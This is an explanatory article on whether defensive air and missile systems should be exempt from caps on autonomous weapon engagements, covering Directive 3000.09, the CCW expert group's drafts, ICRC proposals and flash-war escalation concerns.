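# Self-defense exemptions from limits on autonomous weapons: saturation attacks, misuse and escalation

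## What a cap on autonomous engagements is, and why air defense strains it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person carrying out those steps. Navies and armies have fielded such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Since 2014, states have discussed rules for them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. One possible rule is a cap on how many targets a system may engage, in total or in a given time, before a person must approve more. The cap is meant to keep machines from fighting each other faster than the people responsible can keep up.

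A cap on autonomous engagements is hard to apply to air and missile defense. A defender under a mass raid may need to fire faster than anyone can approve, and a defender that has used up its cap is hit by the rest of the raid. People therefore disagree about whether defensive fire should be exempt from the cap, subject to the same cap as every other use of force, or subject to a looser cap than attacks.

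### What a cap counts

Whether a cap covers air defense depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, noted that no definition had international agreement, and they thought any that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, uses a broader definition, under which an autonomous weapon detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, without direct human input. Goalkeeper and Phalanx, two guns that defend ships against missiles, meet that definition, and PAX names them as early types, though it adds that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*,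 calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person picks the target before activating it, and autonomous if the weapon selects the target after a person activates it. Work classes air defenses with an automatic mode as autonomous, as does the definition at the top of this section, so a cap on autonomous weapons would bind them unless its drafters wrote in an exception.

An engagement is one decision to use force against one target, whether by missile, gun, laser or jamming, and it may take several shots. The Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, according to the U.S. Navy's public fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), so about twenty seconds of continuous fire would empty it. A cap on rounds would mean little for such a gun. Under a cap on engagements, a burst at one missile counts as one engagement, as does a pair of interceptors (the missiles, drones or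 shells that destroy an incoming weapon) launched together at the same target. If they miss and the system fires again, that is a new decision and a second engagement.

A cap on the total might allow a ship ten autonomous engagements without new approval. The ship could use all ten within half a minute, and would then need a person's approval to continue. A cap on the rate might allow four a minute, which the system could sustain all day but never exceed in a burst. For people worried that machines will act faster than humans can follow, a rate cap gives people more time to intervene, while a total cap limits the damage possible before someone has to look. A rate cap would constrain defenders most at the peak of a raid, whereas a total cap would do so near the end, when they may have used up their engagements.

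Militaries already limit autonomous weapons by other means. Work lists limits on the classes of target in the weapon's recognition library, the size of the search area and the length of the search. One of his examples is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American weapon that could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any target that matched its library. The Pentagon developed and tested it but never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

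Limits on area, duration and target type don't restrict the number of attacks. A weapon confined to one area for one hour, and to one type of launcher, may still attack every such launcher it finds there until it runs out of munitions. A cap on engagements applies even when every target clearly fits the permitted type, and few targets fit more clearly than a salvo of incoming missiles.

### The fear of a flash war

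The usual reason for capping autonomous engagements, even if each one is lawful and well aimed, is speed. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, makes the argument by analogy with the stock market. On May 6, 2010, sales that were each reasonable for the seller added up to a crash, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 9 percent in five minutes. A large sale of stock-index futures had set off high-frequency trading programs, which traded the falling contracts back and forth and pushed the price down further. People who stepped in made things worse by selling as well.

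Opposing military systems could do the same. One side's system might classify a movement as an attack and respond, the other side's system might classify that response as an attack, and several exchanges might follow before a commander on either side understood the first. Keeping a person in the process may not help much, since a commander with minutes or less to decide will probably accept whatever the system recommends.

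The center proposes a remedy borrowed from finance, the circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too fast. In war the trigger would be some measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Once tripped, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action while surveillance continued. The center concedes that no one on a battlefield can halt every side the way a stock exchange can halt all trading, but it hopes a treaty could put the mechanism into every side's systems. It also accepts that defending forces might suffer short-term tactical defeats so that a skirmish stays small. A cap is cruder, but each weapon carries its own, and nobody has to measure escalation in mid-battle.

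No flash war has been recorded, so the argument relies on analogy. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, argues that slow decisions gave people time to deliberate and hold back in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Able Archer scare of 1983 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. Those cases are decent evidence that time is valuable, but they don't show whether faster machines would have fired. The essay's clearest example of a spiral also involved human decisions. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone, and Israeli leaders chose to strike the base in Syria that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel struck again. The flash war is best treated as a plausible inference about systems that militaries are still building.

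### One interception, step by step

When a single anti-ship missile flies at a warship, the ship's radar detects it by sending out radio signals and picking up their reflections. Repeated reflections give a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed.

Next the system has to classify the track. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that air defenses generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity. The Phalanx computer engages an object only if it is getting closer, its predicted path leads to the ship, and its speed is within a preset range, which the crew can adjust. Many longer-range missile defenses also use identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. This can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it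 is hostile. To protect civilian traffic, crews generally enter the flight paths of airliners during operations and mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

On bigger systems a person can take over this step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a manual setting in which the operator looks at each track and labels it friend, unknown or hostile, and an automatic setting in which the computer labels it.

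Then the system ranks the threats and assigns a weapon. A close-in gun generally engages the most imminent threat. Israel's Iron Dome, which covers a wider area, first estimates where a rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting.

The system can fire in two modes. In the approve-first mode ("human in the loop" in the literature), it does not fire until an operator approves. In the operator-supervised mode ("human on the loop"), it fires at anything that meets its parameters unless the operator stops it. The operator may also be able to abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (John Hawley, 2017) includes a diagram of an engagement by the Army's Patriot system that shows this option. Finally, the system checks whether the target is still coming, and if it is, the sequence can run again.

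A person can therefore intervene when switching the automatic mode on, when labeling the track, at the moment of firing, and sometimes between launch and impact. A cap applies at the moment of firing. Until the system uses up its allowance of autonomous engagements, the operator can veto a shot; after that, the system needs approval to fire. Scharre and Horowitz point out that these engagements are so short that a supervisor with a veto may not manage to stop the first wrong shot, but can shut the system down before it fires many more.

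### Why the automatic modes exist

Autonomous air defense is decades old. Phalanx entered production in 1978 and first went to sea in 1980, aboard USS Coral Sea. It was the inner layer of a ship's defense, meant to stop whatever got past the other weapons. According to the U.S. Navy, it searches for, tracks and evaluates targets, fires at them, and checks the results on its own.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls longer-range missiles. CSET describes two settings the crew can choose. In one, Aegis identifies threatening targets and prompts the crew to engage them. In the other, called Auto-Special, it fires by itself at anything that meets preset parameters, but a person can halt it. According to SIPRI, full automatic mode is for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot, the Army's land-based counterpart, has a matching pair of modes, and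 the Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* states that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision.

The Army and Navy have used these similar systems quite differently. CSET reports that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it alone. Whether an engagement counts toward a cap would therefore depend on how the system is operated. A Patriot battery's engagements would count in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, where a person authorizes each one.

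Supervised systems are common. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had them or were developing them in 2015. Two years later, SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defenses, a broader category that includes systems that wait for approval.

Automatic modes are built because air defenders have little time to respond. Work says these modes exist to cope with raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. A missile at the speed of sound covers ten kilometers in about thirty seconds. Britain's Rapier air-defense missile takes six seconds from detection to launch, according to a trade-press figure that SIPRI repeats. Launching at one target would therefore use a fifth of the available time, not counting any time a person spends checking whether the track is real.

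In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, said that Aegis could in theory run fully autonomously and that events move too fast for an operator to be in the loop. Operators would instead "command by negation", meaning that they watch the system and cancel engagements. Hawley's view on this point carries more weight because he has no product to sell and spent much of his career as an Army psychologist warning against Patriot's automatic mode. He considers that mode too brittle against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's own guidance told crews to leave it off when Patriot was first fielded in the 1980s. But he accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to approve step by step, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

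In 2003, the US Air Force imposed something close to a cap of zero. After Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, it forbade the batteries to engage anything without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley concludes that this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for authorization. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against them. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

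### Ten engagements, fifteen missiles

Suppose a warship may carry out ten autonomous engagements before someone must approve more. Fifteen missiles attack it, and its radar and interceptors could deal with all of them. That capacity is plausible, since SIPRI cites a report that Russia's S-400 can engage more than 36 targets at once. The first ten engagements succeed, but the system then needs approval before it can engage the other five missiles.

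If the fifteen missiles arrive over ten minutes, the cap barely weakens the defense, because an officer has time to assess the situation and renew the allowance. If they all arrive within half a minute, she has a few seconds to assess the situation and approve five more engagements, and any missile that gets past the defense in the meantime (a "leaker") may hit the ship. The cap has then turned a raid the ship could have handled into a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive together than the defense can engage in the time available. If two of the first ten engagements fail, seven missiles are still coming instead of five.

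Raising the cap from ten to fifteen works only until an attacker learns the number and launches twenty weapons. Approving a second batch of ten in advance is the same as setting the cap at twenty. Removing the cap for defensive fire gives the ship its best chance of surviving, but it also removes the only point at which someone had to look at the screen before the system fired an eleventh time, possibly at an airliner.

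## The case for exempting supervised defensive fire

Supporters of exempting defensive fire from a cap argue that the attacker sets the pace. It decides when a raid begins and how closely its missiles follow one another, and it can spend a week getting the launches approved. The defender has to get its approvals while the missiles are in flight, which may be only half a minute. If a rule required both sides to get a person's consent for every batch of ten engagements, it would hardly hinder the attacker, but the defender could lose a ship while waiting for approval.

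They also point out that defensive weapons mostly shoot at missiles and drones with nobody aboard. Shooting down a missile that would have missed the ship wastes some ammunition, but holding fire on one that would have hit may get sailors killed. Interception should also contribute less to a flash war, because a missile destroyed just short of the defender's ship gives the other side's systems little to respond to, and leaders whose defenses have stopped a raid have fewer deaths to avenge. A treaty cap, on the other hand, would let the enemy work out how many weapons it needs to send.

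The case for exempting supervised defensive fire can rest on the claim that a person with a few seconds to decide adds little, whether or not machines have good judgment. Hawley, who distrusted Patriot's automatic mode, conceded roughly that claim for ballistic missiles.

US defense secretary Pete Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to buying equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone weapons that he signed on September 28, 2026. In it, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, requires a signed explanation for any refused request, and asks lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent,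 2026). The memo did not change the rules for operating these weapons, but it rests on the same premise as the case for exemption, that withholding approval also harms people.

Speed alone would justify too broad an exemption, though. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and the new text suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That passage isn't confined to defense. A commander planning a strike can usually choose when to launch it and wait for human approval, so the case for an exemption is strong only when the enemy determines the timing.

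A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement seems inconsistent with Phalanx and with the Auto-Special setting on Aegis, unless the official did not count those systems as AI.

### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to review autonomous weapons but has exempted some defensive weapons from that review. The directive sets no cap on engagements. It is internal policy, so it binds the department but no other state.

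*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's current policy, requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that each engagement will stay within the time and area the commander intends, and that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

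The most relevant exemption covers operator-supervised weapons used in local defense to intercept attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must target materiel (equipment, not people) and defend an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. The operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A Phalanx that fires by itself at a missile clearly qualifies if a sailor can stop it.

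These conditions match the argument for exemption quite closely, since the enemy is setting the pace, the target is equipment, and people may die if the defense is late. The match is looser on the target, because crewed aircraft are also equipment and the wording does not clearly exclude them.

Three other groups escape the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which engage only targets an operator has selected
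- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as jammers

The jamming exemption doesn't require operator supervision or a defensive purpose, so a jammer that supports an attack could qualify too. Presumably the department cared more about the kind of force than about its purpose.

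The directive is a weaker precedent for a defensive exemption than it first appears. The senior review takes place before development and before fielding, so skipping it saves no time in battle. The danger of a late approval therefore can't be the reason for skipping it. The directive is better evidence that the department considers supervised local defense less risky than other autonomous force. It leaves commanders to decide whether a person should have to approve each shot.

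### From 2012 to 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a narrower exemption. The table compares the provisions that bear on defensive fire.

| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets for supervised defensive weapons | Anything except people selected as targets | Materiel |
| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation attacks, in local defense | Same, where people are present |
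| Installations | Static defense of crewed installations | Static defense of installations with personnel, including by networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard | Defense by weapons on board | Defense by weapons on board, by networked weapons, or by both |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for defending them | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel |
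| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |
| Bounds on an engagement | The time frame that commander and operator intend | That time frame, plus a geographic area |
| Record that a weapon is exempt | None mentioned | Before formal development and again before fielding |

In 2012, a weapon defending a ship had to be on that ship to be exempt from senior review. Since 2023, the exemption has also covered a destroyer's automatic defenses when they protect a nearby supply ship, and a missile battery that protects an air base from some distance away. This suits modern air defenses, whose radars and launchers are in different places and share data. But it also means that the weapon's position no longer limits where the fighting happens.

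The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking their own targets if they lost communications. The 2023 text drops that restriction and adds an exemption for defending uncrewed craft that is looser than the one for crewed ships. The new exemption doesn't mention local defense or require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. On its face, it would cover a weapon that fires at a crewed patrol boat approaching an uncrewed vessel, as long as an operator could stop it.

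The argument from necessity is much weaker for drone boats, because if approval comes late, the navy loses a machine but no crew. A supporter could reply that undefended drone boats are easy to destroy, that a fleet which depends on them needs them to survive, and that most threats to them will be other machines. Those are decent reasons for arming the boats, but they don't explain why the conditions should be looser when no one aboard can be hurt.

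Pentagon officials presented the revision as minor. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 *Introduction* and by then head of the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). An official account carried by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program, described the changes as clarifying which weapons need the extra review. Outside the Pentagon, the Arms Control Association thought the new version was meant to ease the way for autonomous weapons, and the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the clause on uncrewed vehicles made armed robots easier to develop. Horowitz was right about the core of the policy, which barely changed. But Kallenborn's reading better fits the text on uncrewed vehicles, because a weapon that needed two rounds of senior approval in 2012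 may now need none.

### What an exempt weapon must still satisfy

An exempt weapon does not need the senior review but stays subject to the rest of the 2023 directive. Its design must allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The service that buys it must test it realistically, including against an enemy who adapts, and must have lawyers review the purchase. Operators need certified training and a clear way to switch off the automatic functions. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when its forces may fire.

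Two of these duties matter especially for a cap. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A commander could use this duty to impose something close to a cap, for example by ordering that automatic fire last no more than two minutes without a fresh decision. Commanders must also keep an exempt weapon within the exempt uses unless senior officials approve something else, so a crew can't turn a defensive system on enemy positions ashore without that approval.

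In 2023 the department added a definition to its policy under which minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, and doesn't mean never engaging. The policy therefore reflects the argument from necessity, that never firing would prevent mistakes but leave people undefended.

How much protection remains depends on whether people carry out these duties, and there is some reason to doubt that they will. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone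 would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and concerned a separate memo, so it can't show that anyone has neglected Directive 3000.09. But the directive also calls for monitoring after fielding, and exempt weapons depend more on such routine duties than reviewed ones do.

Outsiders also cannot easily check how weapons are sorted into exempt and non-exempt. The services submit weapons for review, and an advisory group will tell them whether a weapon needs it, but only if they ask. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The written record of exempt status is therefore more useful to auditors inside the department than to other governments.

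### The update ordered in 2026

The exemption may change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, so the deadline was September 3. No updated directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

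The memorandum does not mention defensive exemptions, but it orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI, which might favor a wider exemption. It also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, which would be consistent with keeping the operator requirement.

Definitions could matter as much as the exemption. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, an air defense network would itself be a weapon. Its launchers might be hundreds of miles apart, so it would be difficult to say what "local defense" meant for it.

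### How far local defense reaches

The main objection to the exemption is that "local defense" has no stated radius, which is already a problem under the current text. The department did not define the phrase in 2012 or in 2023. The flow chart in the 2023 directive, meant to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review, leaves out the word "local".

The unclear limits of "local defense" hardly matter for Phalanx, since the gun can only hit things close to the ship. But a long-range missile can hit an aircraft far from anyone it threatens, possibly over another country or near an airliner. A program office that wanted to avoid review could call that local defense, since the wording doesn't clearly forbid it.

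Defenders of the exemption reply that supervision and rules of engagement make up for the lack of a set radius. The commander sets the area, the directive requires the weapon to stay within it, and an operator can stop an engagement that goes outside it. They can also argue that any single distance would be arbitrary, because a radius suited to a gun would rule out most defense against ballistic missiles. The exemption's wording partly supports them, since it covers weapons that "intercept" an "attempted" attack, which suggests that an attack must be under way.

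The reply accurately describes how a careful military restrains its own weapons. The military's orders can be far stricter than the directive, as when the Air Force restricted the Army's Patriot batteries in 2003. But a commander can loosen an order as quickly as he tightened it, and a supervisor can enforce a boundary only if she notices in time that the system has crossed it.

Militaries also keep many of their rules of engagement secret, and supporters of the exemption have good reason to want that, because an enemy who knows the limit can plan around it. But secrecy is a drawback for preventing a flash war. Two navies facing each other at sea would each like to know how far out the other's automatic defenses will fire. If one navy keeps its firing radius secret, the limit can still prevent some of its own mistakes, but it gives the other navy no reason to keep its systems on a slower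 setting.

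## The case for limits that ignore defensive purpose

An exemption like the one in Directive 3000.09 requires someone to decide which weapons and which shots are defensive. Other proposals avoid that decision by basing the rules on what a weapon can do and what it shoots at. They apply the same rules to a missile battery that guards a city and a drone that hunts tanks.

The main argument for this approach is that a weapon's purpose depends on its owner's plans, which can change quickly without any change to the weapon. A long-range battery bought to protect an air base can also shoot down aircraft over a neighboring country, and almost every government describes its own forces as defensive. A rival can often see where the battery is and estimate what it could hit, but has to guess what the owner intends. A weapon used for defense can also kill civilians by mistake, as when a crew shoots down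 an airliner it takes for a bomber. The law of war already partly disregards defensive purpose. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as violence against the adversary, in offense or in defense, so a crew defending its own ship must still distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

### The UN experts' draft

The most detailed version of this approach comes from a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and kept a draft that he revised as states commented. The group works by consensus among the convention's 128 parties, so a single government can hold up a text.

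The *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description does not mention attack or defense. It covers a system even if an operator set the target parameters or the system only destroys objects, so it would cover Phalanx.

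Because of the word "can", the draft would cover systems with more than one mode, such as a Patriot battery that is able to fire without approval but whose crew approves every shot. The draft's limit on engagements, though, counts only those a system undertakes autonomously.

The draft's limits appear in a list of measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgment and control. One is to restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographic area and "the number of engagements". Another is to keep the system within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". These measures apply to both interceptors and attack weapons. But the draft leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from the definition in future, which a government could use to seek an exemption for air defenses.

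### Did "number of engagements" survive?

The limit on engagements was still in the draft when the group met for its last session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch listed the limit among the parts of paragraph 36 that states should keep in its September 1 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The chair's suggested rewording that week left out the phrase. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that is not an official record. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and attends as an observer, supported them. Its delegate said the phrase was not redundant because it gave concrete guidance on what "scale" meant. The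 chair presented a revised draft on September 3. In the United Nations transcript, he goes through his changes to the measures on control but doesn't mention a change to this phrase.

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on September 4 but in the early hours of September 5 according to Human Rights Watch. It is unconfirmed whether the phrase on the number of engagements was restored before then. Human Rights Watch doesn't include it in its list of what was cut from the final version, which mentions references to predictability and ethical considerations. This is weak evidence that the phrase survived, because the list covers only major changes and the chair had already dropped the phrase from his suggestions days earlier. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report separately from the July and September 3 drafts, so the wording of a draft doesn't show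 whether the phrase is in the final report. It is safest to treat the phrase as a proposal with substantial support, not as agreed language.

### Capability, and a possible way out for a crew

Before the group adopted the report, the chair read out his understanding of the definition, by then in paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them. He then asked for comments, and no delegation disputed his account.

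The chair's statement is good evidence that states could have written purpose into the definition but didn't. It is less conclusive about what they will do later, since he also called it a working definition.

The definition also excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined "the specific target or specific group of targets", which could matter a great deal to air defense. In the United Nations transcript for September 1, Norway's delegate gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road. The tanks count as a group because they are together in space and time, even though nobody has singled out each one. The chair gave the example of a formation that the personnel had identified, and distinguished it from a category of targets within which the system decides what to engage. The definition still covers a system given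 only a category.

Suppose a ship's radar shows twelve missiles flying in formation, and an officer orders the system to destroy those twelve. She has picked out a specific group, much as Norway's operator picked out a convoy, so she could argue that the system falls outside the definition for this fight. If she had instead switched on the automatic mode an hour earlier, set to attack anything fast and approaching, the system would be choosing targets from a category and would be covered.

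This exclusion would let one human decision authorize many shots without anyone having to show that they were defensive, so an attacker who picked out a convoy could use it too. It would not help much in a raid from several directions, and if the officer had chosen a group of twelve missiles, a thirteenth that appeared later would not be covered. The exclusion also fits awkwardly with the chair's emphasis on capability, because the officer's order does not change the system's ability to choose its own targets. The chair said the provisions should be read together, which leaves states much room to disagree about what they mean.

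States had already argued about how much people must decide in advance. One proposal would have allowed the exclusion only if people had also determined the moment of engagement. Israel objected that the critical judgment is the choice of target, which a person has already made. Singapore proposed that people need only take the anticipated circumstances into account, because nobody can control the weather or an enemy's actions. A strict rule on timing would make the exclusion nearly useless to an air-defense crew, which cannot know exactly when each missile will come within range.

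### The Red Cross would limit the targets

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is one by use, and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC uses the bus to explain that an autonomous weapon may strike some time after a person activates it, when the bus may be civilian again but a tank would still be a military objective.

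The ICRC's examples of permitted targets begin with missiles, so its rule would let a ship's automatic defenses fire at an incoming missile without anyone having to show that the ship was acting in self-defense. The rule would permit most interception on the same terms as any other autonomous force, which removes much of the need for a defensive exemption, at least from limits on target type.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would leave some interceptions in doubt. A commercial quadcopter carrying a grenade or a light aircraft packed with explosives is arguably military only by use. A government could reply that anything converted into a weapon has become military by nature, and the ICRC might well accept that, but its paper doesn't address the point. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents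 people. A weapon triggered by an object that matches the profile of a bomber falls outside that ban, so the two proposals together appear to permit automatic fire at an aircraft with a crew inside.

Allowing a crew to engage only missiles also doesn't make its radar more accurate, so the system could still classify an airliner as a missile.

The ICRC's proposal deals well with harm to civilians and others whom the law protects, but it does much less to prevent a flash war. The ICRC's list of permitted targets also includes tanks, military radars and warships, so a weapon could cross a border and destroy every radar it found without breaking the target rule. In another paper, on its two-tier approach, the ICRC also calls for limits on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Preventing escalation would depend mostly on those limits.

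The July 2026 draft dropped the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, both in its paper and in the September debate. Human Rights Watch's summary of the adopted report does not mention any such restriction.

### Singapore and Türkiye on self-protection

Singapore cited air defense when it objected to one of the proposed requirements on human control, that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. He asked for different wording, which would presumably have applied to every autonomous weapon, rather than an exemption for air defense.

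Ignoring purpose has a real drawback. If the same rule covers interceptors and attack drones, governments will want it to be loose enough for interceptors, and attack drones will be held to that looser rule too. An exemption for defense would at least allow the rule for other weapons to stay strict.

The ICRC has a partial answer. Its delegate told the same meeting that the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a particular attack. An officer who chooses the zone, target type and duration before a raid has already done much of that, and need not do anything more once the missiles are in flight. This defends a general requirement for human control, but not a cap, which requires fresh approval during the raid.

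Paragraph 36D appears to be the measure that stops a system from materially changing its own mission parameters. Just before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the paragraph not to rule out autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", provided they stay within mission parameters that a human has authorized.

Türkiye's statement is narrower than a defensive exemption. It interprets one paragraph, reflects one government's understanding, and still requires prior human authorization. It also doesn't define "self-protection", which could cover a drone that dodges a missile and, in a sense, one that destroys the launcher. But the statement shows how a government can accept a text with no exemption for defense and still record an interpretation that protects its own defensive systems. Türkiye also said that references to control should not be read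 as requiring constant direct human control, and that it opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

### The US and Russian objections, and what states agreed in November

The United States and Russia objected to more than the treatment of air defense. At the March 2026 session, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026) reported this in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban. Human Rights Watch names both countries among those that weakened the final report in September. The report lost its references to design and development, and its scope narrowed from international law in general to the law of war. Human Rights Watch says it still affirms that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with that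 law.

Russia explained its position a week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of control. On that view, a state could adopt a cap for its own forces, but no international rule would require one.

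According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the convention's review conference in November 2026 gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

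So a limit on engagements could still end up in a treaty, in a political declaration or in neither. Support for negotiations is broad, but the convention's practice of deciding by consensus gives a few reluctant military powers disproportionate influence.

### Would the limit bind a missile battery?

The December 2025 wording covers missile batteries, and under it a state should restrict, among other things, the number of a battery's autonomous engagements, but the draft does not specify a number. The ICRC, which wants the measures to be mandatory, acknowledged in the September debate that they set no thresholds. It also said that some of the measures, as the chair had reworded them, require only that users be able to impose a limit, not that they always impose one.

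Suppose a battery has forty interceptors ready and fires two at each incoming missile. It can carry out twenty engagements before reloading. If its commander sets the allowance at thirty engagements, the battery will run out of interceptors before reaching the limit. If she sets it at ten, the limit takes effect in the middle of the raid, as it did for the warship facing fifteen missiles. Either setting seems compatible with the December draft, as long as she can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

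Even the higher number might be useful, because the commander would have to think about how large a fight she expected, and investigators could later compare her allowance with what the battery did. The draft separately asks states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. But an allowance of thirty would not slow an exchange of fire.

If a treaty set a single cap on the number of autonomous engagements, that cap would have to suit weapons that do very different things. Twenty interceptions over a country's own harbor might save a fleet, while twenty autonomous strikes on a rival's radars could start a war. A cap high enough to protect the fleet would hardly restrain the strikes, and lowering it enough to restrain them could result in ships being sunk. Supporters of equal treatment could coherently accept a high cap for everyone and rely on limits on area and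 duration to control attacks, but the cap itself would then contribute little.

States are more likely to let commanders set the number of autonomous engagements. Canada told the group that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that permissive wording would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC takes a position in between, requiring every measure but letting the details vary. Under any of these readings, a commander could allow forty engagements for her interceptors and two for her strike drones. The international rule would not mention defense, but she would have considered it when choosing the numbers.

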